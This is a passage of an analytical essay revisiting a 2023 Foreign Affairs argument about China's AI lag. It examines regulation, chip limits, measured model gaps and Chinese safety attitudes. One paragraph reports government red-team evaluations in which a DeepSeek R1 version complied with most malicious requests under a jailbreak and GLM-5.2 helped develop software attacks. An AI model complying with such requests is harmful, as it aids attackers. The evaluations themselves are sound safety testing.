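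Even so, "at least two or three years" is the least documented number in the essay. It comes from an unstated number of unnamed researchers, and the authors did not say what those researchers were comparing. They also left out the survey's more favourable judgement, which readers would have wanted to know. Ding had held the general view since at least 2019, a year before GPT-3, when *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reported his opinion that China's AI prowess was exaggerated.

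### Regulation, chips and other causes

The essay does not separate the effect of regulation from that of chips, and the survey cannot. All 26 models came out before the deep synthesis rules took effect in January 2023, and 22 of them came out before the American export controls of October 2022. Neither the new rules on generative AI nor the new limits on chips held most of these models back. Alibaba, for instance, planned to train its PLUG model on 128 Nvidia chips for 120 days but cut this to 35 days. It released PLUG in April 2021, before China had any binding rules aimed at algorithms. Older censorship may have discouraged labs from building chatbots at all, but the survey did not test for that.

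There were other plausible causes. Ding pointed out that the best Chinese corporate labs had to meet revenue targets, while OpenAI and DeepMind had more freedom to experiment, so Chinese companies invested in LLMs only after others had shown that they worked. Toner told the Washington Post, in comments that appear in CSET's *Will China Overtake the U.S. on AI?*, that the Chinese government had given companies access to its huge facial recognition datasets and that they had concentrated on surveillance. Language may also have mattered. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter essay from Navigating AI Risks, cites an estimate that 1.4% of the internet is in Chinese and 60.4% in English.

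The case about regulation therefore rested mainly on a forecast of what the April draft would do. Ding, a co-author of the essay, already doubted that forecast. In the interview he expected officials to soften the training data provisions, as they did in July, but to keep companies responsible for political content. The essay mentions that the text was a draft, but not that Ding expected a weaker final version. This omission is a larger flaw than failing to predict the revision, because readers could not tell which burdens were likely to last.

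### What the conclusion needs

CSET's summary of the essay included the claims that China lagged and relied on American research, but left out the claim that China constrained its own labs. Either argument could support the conclusion that America would not lose its lead by regulating AI. Suppose regulation slowed American labs by a fifth while Chinese labs advanced at the old American pace. A two-year lead would last ten years, but a six-month lead would last only two and a half years. If Chinese rules also slowed Chinese labs by a fifth, the lead would not shrink, whatever its size.

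The essay's argument requires China's rules to slow the development of models, not just their release. There is better evidence that they slow release. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* blames heavy state requirements for China's late start, and notes that the first eight approved LLMs reached the public only in August 2023. A lab can keep improving a model while it waits for approval, and the final rules exempted research.

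The slipstream argument also supports the conclusion. If Chinese labs mostly copy American ones, slowing the American labs slows both. But this protects the American lead only while the Chinese labs can't overtake, and copying also saves them effort.

Toner, Xiao and Ding were answering one objection to regulation, so they said less about its benefits than Navigating AI Risks did. An American could accept everything they wrote about China and still oppose a proposed rule as useless. Navigating AI Risks treated the value of regulation as a separate question from the size of the American lead, and argued that the dangers justified safeguards even if they slowed innovation.

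Ding later relied less on the lag. In the 2024 essay on adoption, which cites the *Foreign Affairs* piece, Ding acknowledged that some Chinese models now beat their strongest Western competitors on certain tests. In March 2025, City Journal's *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* reported expert estimates of a gap of six to nine months at most. In May 2026, Ding argued in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that China could have models almost as good as America's and still fall behind in using them, because businesses and armies take decades to absorb a general-purpose technology. This argument holds even if the gap between the models is smaller, but it depends on AI spreading about as slowly as electricity did. Ding conceded that AI might be different if it speeds up its own development.

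## What has happened since 2023: model performance, enforcement and signs of caution

Chinese models came closer to American ones after 2023 than the *Foreign Affairs* essay had led readers to expect, but they had not caught up by late 2026. The CAC approved hundreds of chatbots during that time, and analysts of the rules still disagree about whether Beijing was holding its companies back or helping them.

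### The gap since DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up connected to a Chinese hedge fund, released a model called R1. American share prices fell briefly because a little-known company seemed to have caught up with OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from many tests into one score per model, found a smaller change. On its index, American companies built every leading model from 2023 onwards, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

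Even the longest of these lags is well short of the "at least two or three years" in the essay. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Epoch AI can measure a lag only after a Chinese model has matched an older American one, whereas the essay's sources were guessing how long that would take. But their guess was still wrong, because R1 came out 22 months after GPT-4 and scored far higher, 139 to GPT-4's 126.

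The size of the gap also depends on how an analyst defines it. New models appear every few weeks or months and rarely have identical scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can therefore compare a Chinese model with the next American one above it, the next one below it, or a trend line. R1's score fell between those of two OpenAI models, o1-mini from September 2024 and o1 from December, so R1 was four months behind if compared with o1-mini and one month behind if compared with o1.

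The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, uses trend lines. It borrows a method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as a question:

probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to each of five fields, such as mathematics and software engineering. It then draws one line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, and measures the time between the two lines.

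With this method, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind when it came out in April 2026. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve a task more than 90% of the time if V4 solved it half the time. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its own paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

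The choice of tests explains much of that difference. On three mathematics contests, V4 was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 because both models got nearly everything right. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of translating programs between languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Unpublished tests are better evidence of general ability, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, but it is an agency of one of the two competing governments. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, and was more favourable to the open-weight models than CAISI was. V4 was probably the best open-weight model when it appeared.

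| Chinese model | Measure | Nearest American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Epoch AI index | o1-mini (September 2024) and o1 (December 2024) | 1 to 4 months |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | Epoch AI index | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) and o3 (April 2025) | 3 to 4 months |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Epoch AI index | the same two | about 7 months |
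| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI tests | GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 8 months |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |

The first three lags, which follow from the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's data, show how quickly an estimate can go out of date. Alibaba reached a score of 145 in July 2025, and Moonshot and DeepSeek released models with about the same score in November and December. Google had meanwhile reached 154. The gap narrowed a little with each Chinese release and widened again as American companies released higher-scoring models.

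Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, prompted the most optimistic estimates of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put the gap at three to five months, down from the six to nine months people had been debating. British and American government evaluators then tested the model's hacking skills. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The evaluators did not test K3's general ability, so their result doesn't refute the shorter estimate.

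Newspapers have often given the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index called it "effectively closed" in 2026, with an American lead of 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These percentages don't convert into months. When tests are easy, the leading models all score near full marks, as V4 and GPT-5.5 did in mathematics, and a difference of 3% can represent half a year of progress.

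By late November, the mood had changed again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months as the United States restricted Chinese access to chips and American models. The lead is therefore best measured in months, so the essay was right that there was a lead but wrong about its size.

### Approvals and the cost of censorship

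The CAC allowed the first eight chatbots to open to the public in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, count 64 generative AI services filed with the regulator in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The regulator was probably not trying to ration chatbots, since it let through 302 services in less than a year and a half. But the count leaves out applications that failed or that companies never submitted, and it doesn't show how long each approval took.

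Singer and Sheehan report that the CAC checked compliance through specialised teams, which audited companies mainly to see how often their models gave acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. They suggest two reasons why officials felt able to approve more services. Officials had become more confident that companies could control what their models wrote, and a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Tiananmen does less damage there than in a post that millions of people share.

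The essay predicted that censorship would make Chinese chatbots less useful. The available measurements show that censorship affects what the models write, but not whether it makes them less capable. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Measuring any loss of ability would require two versions of one model, trained identically except for the censorship. The near-perfect scores in mathematics suggest that any loss there is small. It could be much larger for chatbots that discuss history or current affairs, subjects that the tests used to estimate the gap hardly cover.

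### Strict rules, lenient regulators

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, thought that foreigners had misread the Interim Measures. In *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, Zhang (2023) argued that Beijing was trying to strengthen the industry and that regulation would help Chinese companies, at least in the short term. In a longer article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) wrote that the rules gave the public little protection and served mainly to signal what the government wanted and to coordinate the people who would carry it out.

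Zhang warned in 2023 that shielding large technology companies from liability could entrench them and eventually stifle innovation. According to a University of Cologne summary, the later article also warned that when the whole of society is pushing AI forward on orders from above, top officials may learn of serious harm too late to reverse it.

This does not necessarily contradict Sheehan's description of Chinese AI regulation as the most burdensome in the world, because the two scholars are largely talking about different costs. Chinese companies had to complete filings and political tests, which may be expensive, but if Zhang is right, they faced little risk of paying for the harm their products did. American opponents of regulation usually worry about both kinds of cost, so China is a poor precedent for either side of the American debate.

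Singer and Sheehan add an account of when the rules bite. In their view, Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel weak. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

- **2017 to early 2020.** China set out to catch up, with large investments and very little regulation.
- **2020 to late 2022.** Officials believed that China had largely caught up. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis.
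- **Late 2022 to early 2025.** ChatGPT showed that China was behind, just as its economy faltered. The CAC softened the Draft Measures after scholars criticised them and companies, Baidu in particular, lobbied in private. The economic planning agency signed the final version second, directly after the CAC.
- **From early 2025.** R1 restored the leadership's confidence, but growth remained weak.

The account fits the softening of the draft better than any explanation based on the text alone. It also means that the *Foreign Affairs* essay treated the April draft as a sign of future policy just as policy was turning the other way. Its weakness is that confidence and growth rose and fell together until 2025, so the first three periods can't show which of them changed policy.

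The fourth period is a better test, because the two finally diverged. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tightening. Provincial officials reportedly screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers, and some of its employees handed in their passports. Labels on AI-generated content became compulsory in September 2025. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions that, according to the University of Cologne, treat emotional dependence as a risk of its own. This looks more like a return of control than a crackdown, and most of it would not slow a lab training a new model. Limits on travel and recruitment might, but they come from the government's fear of losing secrets, not from its AI rules.

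### Rules, chips and money

Rules that restrict training data should make a lab's model worse for a given amount of computing, whereas a chip shortage reduces the amount of computing the lab can use.

Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came out within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025 and each took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Alibaba's model scored 145 and OpenAI's scored 140, so Chinese rules had evidently not made Alibaba's training less productive than OpenAI's. But one pair of models is weak evidence, and other factors may have affected the scores. OpenAI gave its model away and may have kept its best methods for products it sells, while Alibaba may have trained its model on the output of American models.

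The difference in scale is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 16 times as many. It labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if the true number were half as large, the difference in computing would be an obvious reason for the lag.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations credits American export controls with helping to create the seven-month lead. DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, and American officials said it had trained the model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Trade records also point to smuggling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

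McGuire's explanation fits the earlier years less well. Singer and Sheehan think the first controls, in October 2022, had a modest effect because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits. Yet the longest lag that Epoch AI found, 14 months, must have come before R1, so Chinese labs were further behind when chips were easier to get. Inexperience probably mattered more then, since none of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's survey resembled the one that led to ChatGPT.

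Money is another constraint. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to research that Stewart summarises. Investment in Chinese AI start-ups also fell by nearly half in the year to early 2025. Singer and Sheehan attribute the fall partly to regulatory scrutiny, so the rules may slow labs indirectly by putting off investors. For 2025 and 2026, though, there is direct evidence of a computing shortage but no direct evidence that regulation slowed training.

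American officials also say that Chinese labs save effort through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted this way. If so, distillation supports the essay's slipstream argument, but it also helps explain why Chinese labs fell only months behind.

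### Military and scientific caution

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET examined what Chinese defence specialists had written about using AI in war. He reviewed more than 50 academic articles, according to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*. Many of their authors feared that AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war.

CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes Chinese specialists' worries that untrustworthy AI systems could kill civilians, attack friendly forces and be less effective in battle. The specialists also doubted that the Chinese military had good enough data, sensors, communications and testing. Many of them wanted it to develop AI it could trust, which is a reason to spend more on the technology. According to Shimabukuro (2026), whose summary was produced with AI assistance, a later study by the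 same researchers treats the obstacles as problems the military is trying to solve. So although the articles are good evidence that Chinese experts see the risks, they only weakly suggest that China would hold back.

Civilian researchers have also looked for dangers in Chinese models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It rated nine as medium risk and three as low risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT withheld the models' names in most of its results, so customers could not use those results to choose a safer product.

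American evaluators did name the models. NIST found that a version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones. In ten test tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop software attacks. CAISI ran it on its own servers, without any filters Zhipu adds to its public service, while the American models had their filters on, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference for people who use Zhipu's website. It is fair for people who download the model, who can also remove its built-in safeguards.

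Chinese censorship has thus not produced strong protection against frontier risks as a by-product.

### Official warnings and the race for influence

Chinese leaders have spoken about these risks more often since 2023. Singer and Sheehan trace the change partly to contact with foreign researchers. Before then, "AI safety" in China mostly meant content control. Senior academics close to the government then began to warn of catastrophic risks such as loss of human control. In July 2024 the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. In 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. A new association, which calls itself China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, opened that year with apparent government support.

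Talks between the two governments achieved less. When the two sides met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent some of its leading technical specialists to discuss safety, but China sent mainly diplomats, who had other priorities, and the talks stalled.

The warnings have not led Beijing to support a pause either. In a later article for Carnegie, Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang describe official pushback against calls for an AI slowdown. They found Chinese technologists and policy specialists sceptical of the idea rather than flatly opposed to it, much like their American counterparts. An American who favours a slowdown could therefore find people in China to discuss it with, but could not say that Beijing had agreed to one.

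Some American politicians see China's international AI policy as a bid for influence. The House Homeland Security Committee calls the free release of Chinese models a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on them. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations makes the milder argument that cheap, open models spread easily in poorer countries and carry different values with them. Singer and Sheehan say China wanted to build a system of governance on its own terms when it published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. A government can seek influence and fear an accident at the same time, so China's desire for influence doesn't show that its warnings are insincere. Binding tests for dangerous abilities would be stronger evidence that Beijing means them, but the safety standard in force since November 2025 doesn't include any.
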